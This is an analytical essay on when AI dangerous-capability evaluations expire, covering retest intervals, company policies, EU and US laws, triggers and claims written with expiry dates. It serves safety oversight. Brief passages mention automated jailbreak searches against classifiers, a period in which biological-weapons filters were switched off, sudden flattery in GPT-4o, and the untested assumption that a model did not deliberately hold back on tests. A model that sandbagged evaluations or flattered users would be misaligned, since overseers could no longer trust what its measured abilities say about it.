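AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts this lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On short hacking tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On AISI's simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has so few networks.

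The lag starts at the closed model's release, so a safety claim published three months later has between one and four months left on these figures. The lag also means that claims about open models last longer. If the best closed models are 10 months from some danger level, open models should be 14 to 17 months from it.

AISI probably underestimates the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to elicit their abilities. Its figures cover only hacking, and it warns that the lag doesn't predict how soon open models will match the latest jumps in ability. If the lag did hold for Mythos Preview, from April 2026, open models would match it between August and November. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July, was still well short of Mythos Preview. On AISI's corporate network test, Kimi K3 got about as far as Opus 4.6, from five months earlier.

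Measuring only the lag in ability can also miss differences in cost. At advertised prices, one run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was weaker on the networks, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

### Benchmarks and real work

All of these durations come from benchmarks, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam converted models' general benchmark scores into METR-style time horizons and compared them with company data on tasks that staff had given to agents. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model on 1 September, Naam estimates a horizon of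 26.7 hours from benchmarks, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate varied a lot with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time when checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code that runs finished models.

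Based on these numbers, the internal 50% time horizon appears to be around two or three hours, roughly a tenth of the 27 hours METR measured for the best public models. So the gap is far smaller at 50% success than at 80%. If an agent nearly always fails at a few kinds of task, it may never reach 80% on anything but very short work, however good it is at the rest. Critics of Naam's post have also suggested that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If a fifth of them were, no agent could score above 80%.

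A gap of this kind makes a margin last longer, but not indefinitely. If a real attack or research project requires a benchmark horizon k times as long as its actual length, the margin lasts log₂ k doublings longer. Naam's factor of 33 adds 5 doublings, or 18 months at the current pace, and a factor of 10 adds 12 months.

Anyone who adds those months should first check whether the danger level already includes them. METR's does, at least in part, because its judgement that 20 hours was safe relied on agents being less capable in real use than on benchmarks. METR treats benchmark results as a rough upper limit on real ability, since agents that could solve hour-long programming problems also made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

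Naam also argues that progress on real work is much slower, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew so little between June and October. OpenAI's other figures suggest faster progress. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March, and by October the odds of success had nearly tripled. If each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds by 1.8, as on METR's test, that is about 1.8 doublings in seven months, or one every 3.8 months. This rough estimate assumes that researchers gave the agents equally hard tasks in both months. But it is close to METR's 3.6 months, so the objection looks much stronger against the level of benchmark horizons than against their growth rate.

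The size of the gap should depend on the danger. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Hacking is closer to programming than to designing evaluations. But AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so its results probably overstate what a model could do against a well-defended company.

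### When ability arrives in jumps

Each doubling of ability halves the ratio of the danger level to the measured level, so the doubling time is effectively the half-life of the safety margin. This half-life is less reliable than that of a radioactive material because leading AI models come out a few at a time, and a single one can eliminate the whole margin. A radioactive sample contains so many atoms that the randomness averages out.

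Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on METR's revised test. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, an increase of 1.2 doublings. The measurements are noisy, so the true increase may have been smaller or larger. If the danger level had been 10 hours, the formula would have put the margin at a little over three months at the current pace, but the margin would have ended when Opus 4.6 was released.

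A simple model shows how much this matters. In it, progress comes only in jumps of that size, at random times, and averages one doubling every 3.6 months, so there is a jump about every 4.2 months on average. By the formula, a margin of one doubling should last 3.6 months, but there is a 38% chance that a jump will eliminate it within two months and a 43% chance that it will last longer than 3.6. A margin of 2.9 doublings, like the one in the worked example, takes three jumps to cross. By the formula, it should last 10 months, but there is about a 17% chance that it will be gone within six.

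Larger jumps would make early failure more likely. AISI doesn't know whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one, and a reader estimating how long a margin will last can't know either. When the margin is smaller than the largest recent jump, the formula's estimate in months means very little, and the claim is reliable only until someone releases another model.

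## Decide when to test again

An estimate of how long a safety margin will last is useful only if someone tests again before the margin runs out. A developer can set a date for the next test, wait for a trigger such as a new model, or run some tests continuously. Most company policies and laws combine fixed dates with triggers. Many of the gaps they allow between tests are now longer than the time AI abilities take to double, though they looked short when doubling took seven months.

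### Fixed dates, triggers and continuous testing

Testing on fixed dates can catch changes that nobody announced, because it happens whether or not anyone suspects a problem. However, a change can go unnoticed between tests. If Heron's developer tests every six months and a dangerous change is equally likely to happen at any time, the change will go undetected for three months on average and six at worst, plus however long the test takes. The cost is predictable, but much of it goes to retesting things that haven't changed.

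A trigger leads to a retest sooner when the change is easy to see, such as new weights or a new tool. It requires little work when little is changing. But someone has to watch for changes, and nobody can write a trigger for a change they haven't thought of. The retesting also tends to fall just before a release, when the developer has the least time for it.

Continuous testing can reveal a change within days, as SecureBio's repeated runs of BioTIER did for refusal rates. It suits tests that a computer can run and grade. At the average price AISI paid per attempt, repeating Heron's 200 attempts every week would cost about $104,000 a year. Weekly testing would also produce two or three false alarms a year at the usual 5% significance level. A larger problem is that repeating the same few tests misses anything they were not built to measure, and a developer may gradually tune its models to pass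 them.

For fixed dates, the developer can work backwards from the estimated end of the margin:

latest start = time left − time to test − time to add protections

Heron's successors reach the danger threshold in about 10 months, by the formula in the previous section. Because progress comes in jumps, the developer might plan for six months instead. If testing takes one month and adding stronger safeguards takes two, the next test has to start within three months.

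The interval should then shrink as the margin does, because a fixed interval is most likely to be too long when the margin is small. Suppose a successor tested after five months succeeds 11% of the time, which puts it about 1.2 doublings from the 20% threshold, or 4.3 months at the current pace. With three months set aside for testing and safeguards, the developer has little more than a month before it must start again.

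### Anthropic's interval, from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Under it, the company would run its full set of tests after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) or three months of improvements to an already trained model.

How often the compute trigger would be reached depends on the pace of progress. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, which increases effective compute ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes log 4 / log 9 of a year, or 7.6 months. The three-month limit would have been reached well before that, so it mattered more than the compute trigger when Anthropic doubled it to six months in October 2024.

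Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that its most recent evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline and that the extra days allowed better elicitation. Some of the evaluations had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. According to the policy's change log, the three-month rule had led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods.

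This is a good reason, since repeating a rushed test only repeats its errors. The longer interval also suited the pace in 2024, when time horizons doubled about every six months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons double 1.7 times in six months.

The six-month rule was also less strict than it sounds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one the company had tested fully. A model qualified if its effective compute had grown by a factor of four, or if six months' worth of further training and better elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no way to measure those improvements directly. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing.

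Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and replaced this arrangement with Risk Reports, which cover the dangers of all its models together. In version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic commits to publishing "a Risk Report every 3-6 months." Each report describes the company's models and actions on a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It includes every publicly deployed model and any internal model that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, the internal models included are those doing large-scale research autonomously.

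Anthropic also publishes analyses outside its regular schedule. It publishes one when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that an internal model is significantly riskier, so a slow assessment delays the deadline.

The new commitment also covers safeguards, internal use and the overall level of risk. But it sets a deadline for a report, not for tests as the old one did. A Risk Report has to present evaluations of each model it covers, but Version 3.4 does not require those evaluations to be new. If Heron's developer had the same policy, it could repeat the 5% figure in every report for as long as it offered the model.

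### Reports that arrive on time and still describe old models

Anthropic has met its deadline so far. It published its first Risk Report in February 2026 under the new policy, which took effect on 24 February. The second came out on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). If the first report appeared on the day the policy took effect, the gap was 171 days, ten days short of six months. The third is due by mid-February 2027.

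The August report has a coverage date of 15 July, using the full 30 days allowed. Someone who reads it just before the next deadline will therefore learn about the company as it was seven months earlier. Anthropic introduced the allowance so that it could prepare thorough reports without having to add last-minute changes. thezvi (2026) comments in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

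Independent reviews take even longer. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR published the review on 8 May, a month after Anthropic announced the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, on 5 November. METR agreed that the models of 15 July, the report's coverage date, posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. That disagreement became public 113 days after the coverage date, or about one doubling time.

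In August, Anthropic revised its February assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low" because it had since found a gap in its safeguards. It might not have revisited that assessment if a second report hadn't been scheduled.

Deadlines have also continued to reduce quality somewhat. For the August report, Anthropic gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it to check the draft section on misalignment. The check took 24 minutes and produced criticisms, including that one part was more reassuring than the full record supported. The Next Web reports that Anthropic considered the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address two of them in more detail. A check this quick could run every week, although a Claude model is not an independent judge of Claude models.

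### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both started with numerical intervals and later dropped them. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI planned to test after every doubling of effective compute or major algorithmic breakthrough. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, the doubling rule alone would require a test about every 3.8 months.

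The second version, from April 2025, ties testing to events. It applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and to agents that substantially extend what AI can do, including agents used only inside the company. It also applies to smaller updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable, and to deployment changes that mean an existing assessment no longer reasonably applies. OpenAI justified the change by saying that reasoning models were now improving frequently without major new training runs, and that automated tests could keep up with the faster pace. An old compute interval would miss many such improvements. But the new rule sets no deadline for testing a model again if nobody notices a change.

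In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. The sixfold increase would take almost ten months at the same rate, so the three-month limit was again the stricter rule. The 2025 versions call for regular testing without saying how often. They keep the first version's useful alert threshold, which is set low enough that a model still below it should not reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. Whether this works depends on the testing interval. A threshold that leaves room for three months of progress is too high if the next test is nine months away.

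*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 review by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies on how often they promise to test. Seven scored 10% or less. Anthropic scored 100% because its policy at the time set both a time interval and a compute interval. It dropped that combination two months later. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90% for promising to test every three months or after a sixfold improvement in performance. Microsoft commits to re-evaluating models at least every six months to account for better fine-tuning and tools, so its rule is one of the few that apply to a model whose weights have not changed.

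The reviewers scored what companies wrote down. A company that states no interval may still test often, but outsiders can't tell when a test is overdue.

### What the law requires after release

The EU AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't say how often to repeat the evaluations. The details are in the Code of Practice from July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply. A signatory gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model and must update the report if there are reasonable grounds to think that the case for the model's safety has been materially undermined.

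The Code's examples of such grounds cover most of the ways a result can expire. They include further training, new tools, more inference compute, serious incidents and material improvements in evaluation methods. The last is unusual because it can be a reason to reopen an assessment even if the model is the same. If the company makes the change, it has to complete the update before releasing the changed model.

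Signatories also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. Between full assessments, they run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at points they define in advance. These can be dates, amounts of training compute or stages of development.

The word "materially" leaves the company a lot of discretion. *Silent Updates* points out that terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification" rarely come with a behavioural threshold. The European Commission's guidelines set a threshold at a third of the compute used to train the original model, but mainly to decide when another company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties. This threshold is a poor indicator of danger, since the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed can add a lot of ability with very little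 compute.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. After release, it must review the framework at least once a year and report critical safety incidents. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

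Williams and Freund (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*) think Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the same information as the Californian summaries and the EU reports. If so, publishing a report more often would add only modest extra work for a company that already prepares the quarterly one. SaferAI's reviewers note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A framework that sets a specific testing interval is easier to violate than one that promises regular testing, so the fine may also discourage developers from committing to an interval.

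New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows California's approach, including the yearly review. None of the three laws requires a developer to rerun its dangerous-capability tests on an unchanged model by a fixed date. The EU rules come closest, because a new attack or a better test method can force an update, but only after someone notices the new attack or method.

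### The intervals beside the pace of progress

The table below compares these intervals with a doubling time of four months, slightly slower than METR's latest estimate. The last column shows what a 5% success rate like Heron's would become in a successor that keeps up with the trend, assuming as before that each doubling multiplies the odds of success by 1.8.

| Rule | Longest gap | Doublings | 5% becomes |
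|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests, 2023 to 2024 | 3 months | 0.75 | 8% |
| Naver's tests | 3 months | 0.75 | 8% |
| California's summaries on internal use | 3 months (default) | 0.75 | 8% |
| Anthropic's tests, October 2024 to February 2026 | 6 months | 1.5 | 11% |
| Microsoft's tests | 6 months | 1.5 | 11% |
| EU updates for the most capable models | 6 months | 1.5 | 11% |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports, counted from the coverage date | 7 months | 1.75 | 13% |
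| California's yearly framework review | 12 months | 3 | 23% |

Only the yearly interval is long enough for a system that starts at 5% to pass Heron's 20% threshold, and the yearly review covers a policy, so nobody should rely on it to catch a dangerous model. But a system that starts at 10% would reach 21% in six months, so an interval that is safe for one model can be too long for another. These figures assume smooth progress, and a large jump could take a system past the threshold soon after a test.

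Some of the intervals have triggers that should prompt a check before the interval ends. For example, a strong new Anthropic model should get its own analysis at release. The table shows how long a result could go without a check if no trigger occurs.

### Changes that nobody notices in time

If evaluators wait for a visible jump in ability before testing again, the more capable system will already exist, and may be in use, by the time anyone sees the jump. Anthropic has described this happening with the speed of its own research. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) summarises a stock-market filing from 2 November in which the company said that it might imminently reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, and that it had in the past failed to notice such an acceleration until after it occurred.

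Eight days later, Anthropic filed an amendment saying that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The system card for its newest model, dated the day before the amendment, said that the model itself did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

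Anthropic could make this call early because the trigger in Version 3.4 is a doubling in the rate of progress that the company either observes or expects. A trigger based only on a released model's scores would not have fired. Expectations are easier to dispute than scores, and METR had already found it plausible that the July models exceeded the threshold. However, only a trigger based on a forecast can fire before the dangerous model exists.

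The safeguard gap that led to the August correction went unnoticed for longer. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with Anthropic's models to produce training data. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging.

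Any of the usual designs could have missed this gap. No new model or announced change triggered a retest. The first Risk Report appeared while the gap was open, but it did not consider those platforms. Continuous monitoring missed the gap because the traffic never reached the monitors. A test that sends a dangerous request through every route people can use to reach the model, and checks that something blocks it, would have worked. Such a test takes little enough effort to run daily. Anthropic later had a model search the old conversations, and staff who read the most worrying ones found no clearly concerning misuse.

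Companies can also have reasons not to notice that they have crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic's earlier policy gave the company an incentive not to declare a crossing, because doing so could require very costly protections or even a pause. The current policy reduces this problem by attaching lighter consequences to some thresholds, but those consequences also provide less protection.

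A simpler trigger leaves less room for judgement. In early 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, and called the necessary assessments more subjective than it would like. It had therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Judging whether a model is more capable than an earlier one is much easier than judging whether it is dangerous, and a mistake leads only to an unnecessary report.

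Companies can also miss external changes in risk, such as better-equipped attackers or cheaper elicitation. SaferAI's reviewers gave ten of the 12 companies 10% or less for monitoring such changes. A company that watches only its own models would not retest Heron after a rival published a scaffold that raised Heron's success rate from 5% to 24%.

### Triggers for capability, drift and components

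Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing "material change" with three more specific triggers, each leading to a different duty.

- A **capability trigger** fires if a change moves benchmark scores beyond a set limit, significantly alters refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or introduces a dangerous ability that was absent before. The provider then has to evaluate the system fully again.
- A **drift trigger** fires if the system's answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a calibrated limit, for instance if it follows a required output format less often under the same model name. The provider has to update its documentation.
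- A **component trigger** fires if the provider modifies something around the model, such as the system prompt, a classifier, the tools, the routing or the inference budget. The provider has to log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical limits only as illustrations. Choosing real limits means deciding which behaviours matter and how much change is acceptable, and they leave those questions open.

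Using the capability trigger requires measuring the capability to find out whether it has changed. A short automated test can do this first, followed by a full evaluation if the score changes. This works only if the short test responds to the same changes as the full evaluation. Many of the gains described earlier appeared only with better tools or larger budgets, and a short test that runs Heron for 2 million tokens would miss an improvement that appears only at 50 million.

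The proposal would have helped in several of the earlier cases. When Google apparently added a filter to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a component trigger would have led to an announcement, and the 28-point rise in refusals might also have set off the capability trigger. Drift monitoring could have revealed GPT-4o's sudden flattery in April 2025 if its prompts had included some that elicited it. The bug that kept deleting Claude Code's earlier reasoning would have been harder to catch. Nobody had decided to change that component, so nobody would have logged a change, and a set of short prompts would not have exposed a fault that appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour.

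Component triggers may be the most useful of the three, because a provider knows when it has edited a system prompt without measuring anything. But they only require the provider to disclose the change. If DeepSeek gave a model web access, outsiders would learn about it but would still have to decide whether to test again. A provider could also list in each safety report the components on which the result depends. Changing one of those would then require a new test, while other changes would only go into the log.

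All three triggers respond to changes in the provider's system. They would not fire when attackers find a better jailbreak or outsiders build a new scaffold, so they need to be combined with a fixed testing schedule or with the EU Code's broader grounds for retesting. They also apply mainly to models that a provider hosts, because nobody can impose a logging duty on everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

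Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that companies could game any threshold of this kind. A provider could split a large update into several small ones that each stay below the limit. Measuring every version against the last fully tested one, rather than the one just before it, would prevent this. A provider that knows the reference prompts could also keep its answers to them steady while its behaviour changes elsewhere. Changing the prompts regularly and letting qualified outsiders use private ones would make that harder, though Abraham and Bucknall don't expect either measure to eliminate the problem. They also want legal protection for outsiders who test systems in good faith, because many providers' terms restrict benchmarking.

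### Time, money and testers

How often anyone can run a thorough test depends mostly on people. The EU Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Outside testers seldom get that long before a release, according to the list that miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, compiled with the help of an AI model:

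- METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024 and about three weeks for GPT-5 in 2025, the longest documented access among recent models.
- UK AISI tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days in early 2026.
- SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026.

The list includes only models for which someone published a duration, so it can't show what is typical, and its author only spot-checked the entries. It does show that some tests informing major releases had less than a fifth of the time the Code recommends. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop.

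Giving every model 20 business days would strain the few organisations that do this work. One team working without a break could complete 12 or 13 such evaluations a year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 about two and a half months apart. Four developers releasing at that pace would produce around 19 models a year, and retests of older models would add to the workload. Anthropic says in Version 3.4 that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for outside review of reports like its own. Reviewers also need to be independent of the company, which further reduces the number who qualify.

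METR has tried two ways of covering more with the same staff. One is to rely mainly on the developer's own data. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It added a few of its own tests during ten business days of access. This is efficient, but errors in the company's tests carry over into the outside assessment. METR did the work under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

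The other way is to assess several companies at once over a fixed period. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. With a fixed period, all four companies are assessed over the same dates, and the deadline doesn't depend on their release schedules. The report also covers internal agents, which tests tied to public releases can miss. But METR published it on 19 May, and by then both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had appeared.

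Automation can take over some of the testing. In October 2026, Anthropic completed an automated system that searches for jailbreaks in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the goal was to match or exceed what all the participants in its public bug bounty could find together. To check this, the company compared the system with bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers that ran from April to September. A system like this can attack every new version of a classifier as soon as it is ready, which human testers can't do. Anthropic made the comparison itself, and the result is weak evidence about attacks in other fields.

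Given these limits, it makes sense to reserve experts for questions that automated tests can't answer. For Heron, the developer could send a few hundred prompts through every access route each day and repeat the 200 break-in attempts each week, with a larger token budget once a month. It would look more closely after a change in the weights, the tools or the classifier, a published jailbreak, or a markedly better scaffold. The expert evaluation would follow whenever the results of any of these checks changed, and in any case would begin by the latest start date calculated from the remaining margin. For the successor with the 11% success rate, that date is about five weeks away, and 20 business days of testing would take up most of the time until the next evaluation was due.

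## Write the claim with its conditions and expiry

A retest date helps only the people who know about it. If Heron's developer plans to test again in three months but publishes "Heron is safe for cyber use", others may still quote it a year later. The developer can prevent some of this by including the conditions and expiry date in the claim.

*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) lists what readers need to see before they can check a public claim against its evidence: the system evaluated, the comparator, the threshold rule, the state of the safeguards, the kind of attack and the remaining uncertainty. The claim "Heron is safe for cyber use" identifies only the system, and only vaguely. It also can't expire, because nobody has said what would make it false.

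### A worked claim

"Heron cannot reliably break into a network" is better, since the developer defined "reliably" as a 20% success rate. But readers still don't know which Heron, which networks or how much effort. A fuller version, with invented details, might read:

> The snapshot heron-2026-11-02 succeeds on fewer than 20% of attempts to break into small, undefended simulated company networks, if each attempt uses at most 50 million tokens. From 2 to 27 November 2026, testers gave it ten attempts at each of the 20 networks in version 1.3 of the test. It succeeded on 10 of the 200 attempts (5%), all on three of the networks, and nine of those successes took less than 25 million tokens. The 95% upper bound for these networks is 8.3%, which is 11.7 points below the 20% threshold. The testers turned off the request filter and used a copy of the snapshot that the developer had trained not to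 refuse. The model had a command line, a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger, in version 4.2 of the developer's scaffold, but no web access. Two engineers spent 15 working days improving this set-up and read 60 of the failed runs. Nobody trained the model to hack. This claim lapses on 27 February 2027, or earlier if the developer serves different weights under this name, gives the model a tool that the testers did not, or lowers the 20% threshold, or if anyone gets a success rate above 10% on these networks. If the developer has not renewed the claim within 30 days of a lapse, it will offer the command line only to vetted customers until it has.

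In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) recommends deciding in advance which results would support a claim, defeat it or leave it unresolved. In an invented example, a law firm accepts AI-drafted memos if at most 3% have serious defects after review. One defect in 200 memos puts the upper bound on the defect rate at 2.35%, which supports the claim. Two defects put it at 3.11%, which leaves the claim unresolved even though the observed rate is only 1%. With 18 defects, even the lower bound is 5.90%, which defeats the claim.

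By that standard, the evidence supports the claim about Heron for these 20 networks. The evidence is weaker for networks in general, so the developer should report how many of the 20 Heron broke into. If all ten successes had come from just one of the 20, the upper bound on the share of similar networks Heron could break into would be 21.6%, and a claim about networks in general would be unresolved.

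The figure for 25 million tokens lets readers calculate the slope that McFadyen and colleagues use. The success rate rose from 4.5% at half the cap to 5% at the cap, which is a slope of about 1.7 percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. A larger budget alone therefore seems unlikely to use up the margin, though this estimate rests on only ten successes.

The testers removed the safeguards, so the claim doesn't depend on them and won't need review if the developer later weakens a filter. A developer that wants to rely on its safeguards needs a second claim about them, which will usually expire sooner.

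The version of the test belongs in the claim because a small change in format can hide a difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example. OpenAI reported that its o3 and o1 models both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, using a format in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio later ran the harder format it recommends, in which the model has to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

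The expiry date is based on the upper bound, a success rate of 8.3%. By the same conversion as before, that is about 1.7 doublings below the 20% threshold, or roughly six months at the current pace. Subtracting one month for testing and two for adding protections leaves three months. That pace is for new models, so the date is somewhat cautious for a frozen snapshot, but it is also the right time to start testing a successor.

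The last two paragraphs of the claim borrow from *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), which contains a draft safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. RobotCorp's main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. "Unacceptable" means a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty.

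The claim covers a named combination of model version, scaffold and permissions. If RobotCorp changes any of the three, the agent may still propose code but can't merge it into the product until the agent passes a new validation. Barrett and colleagues stress that the company keeps the claim current throughout the three months rather than assuming that nothing will change. Much of RobotCorp's evidence is still "to be gathered", so the example shows how to write such a claim but doesn't support the 1 in 10,000 figure.

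### What published reports leave out

Reporting standards already cover much of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, developed after consulting 23 experts. A report should give the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty. Two criteria come close to an expiry rule, because the developer should state what would falsify its conclusions and predict how models will perform in the near future, but the checklist has no item for an end date.

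Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025 with this standard: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 23 criteria, at least one report fully met eight, and at least one partly met another eight. None met the other seven. All three reports lacked sample test questions, full details of elicitation and concrete conditions that would falsify the conclusions. Readers most need the last two to judge whether a result has lapsed.

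The comparison is small and relies partly on judgement, and all three authors had helped write the standard. The reports also predate STREAM, so the developers could not have followed it. But these were among the most detailed reports of their time, which suggests that the average report was worse.

*Evaluation Cards*, whose template has a place for re-evaluation triggers, provides broader and more recent evidence. Its live platform covers about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models, mostly on ordinary benchmarks. Of the entries, each covering one model on one measure, 96.5% lack at least one setting needed to repeat the run, most often the token limit. In every entry for an agent test, the fields for the evaluation's plan and limits are empty. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic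 settings and the developers filled in none.

The platform also has a field that shows whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, retired or superseded, but nobody has filled it in for any benchmark. The field is new and voluntary, so the blanks are weak evidence about whether developers would be willing to fill it in. For now, though, a reader can't use the platform to find out whether a result is still current.

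### Tie each assumption to a signal

A claim can fail in its second week, and a published end date won't help anyone notice. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), older industries deal with this by maintaining a safety case, the argument that a system is safe, from the start of development until they retire the system. British nuclear engineers began using safety cases in 1965. The paper criticises AI researchers for concentrating on the moment of deployment.

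Cârlan and colleagues have proposed a version for AI called a dynamic safety case. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, summarise how it works. The developer links each claim to a live measurement, a "safety performance indicator", and partly automated software helps to revise the argument as the measurements change. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a safety case about hacking. For Heron, the links might look like this:

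| Assumption | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Users get the tested weights | A change detector on the API raises an alarm | Identify the change; test any new weights |
| Attackers have no better tools than the testers had | A monthly run with the best public scaffold exceeds 10% | Repeat the full test |
| Few attackers spend more than 50 million tokens per attempt | The price per token halves | Retest with double the budget |
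| The testers found most of what Heron can do | Another team exceeds 10% with the same tools | Fix the method, then recheck other results |
| 20% is the right threshold | Attackers do damage with a weaker model | Reconsider the threshold |
| Heron did not hold back | No reliable signal | State the assumption openly |

Without such a table, the developer decides at its own discretion whether to reopen a claim. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one company's promise to update its safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" and calls for more detail about what would count as necessary.

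Besides raising an alarm, a signal could update the estimate of risk. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) do this for the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself, using measurements of indicators derived from the safety case. Doing the same for AI misuse is harder, because nobody has a well-tested model of how a benchmark score translates into harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which works through a hypothetical case about hacking, leaves this kind of updating to future work.

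Developers also need to choose the statistical test behind each signal carefully. Lee and colleagues' template for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U" relies partly on the new version showing no statistically significant decline from the previous one. Suppose Heron's success rate rises from 5% to 9%, then 14%, then 20% over three updates, with 200 attempts each time. None of the three increases is significant at the usual 5% level (p is about 0.12 for the first), yet Heron has reached the danger threshold.

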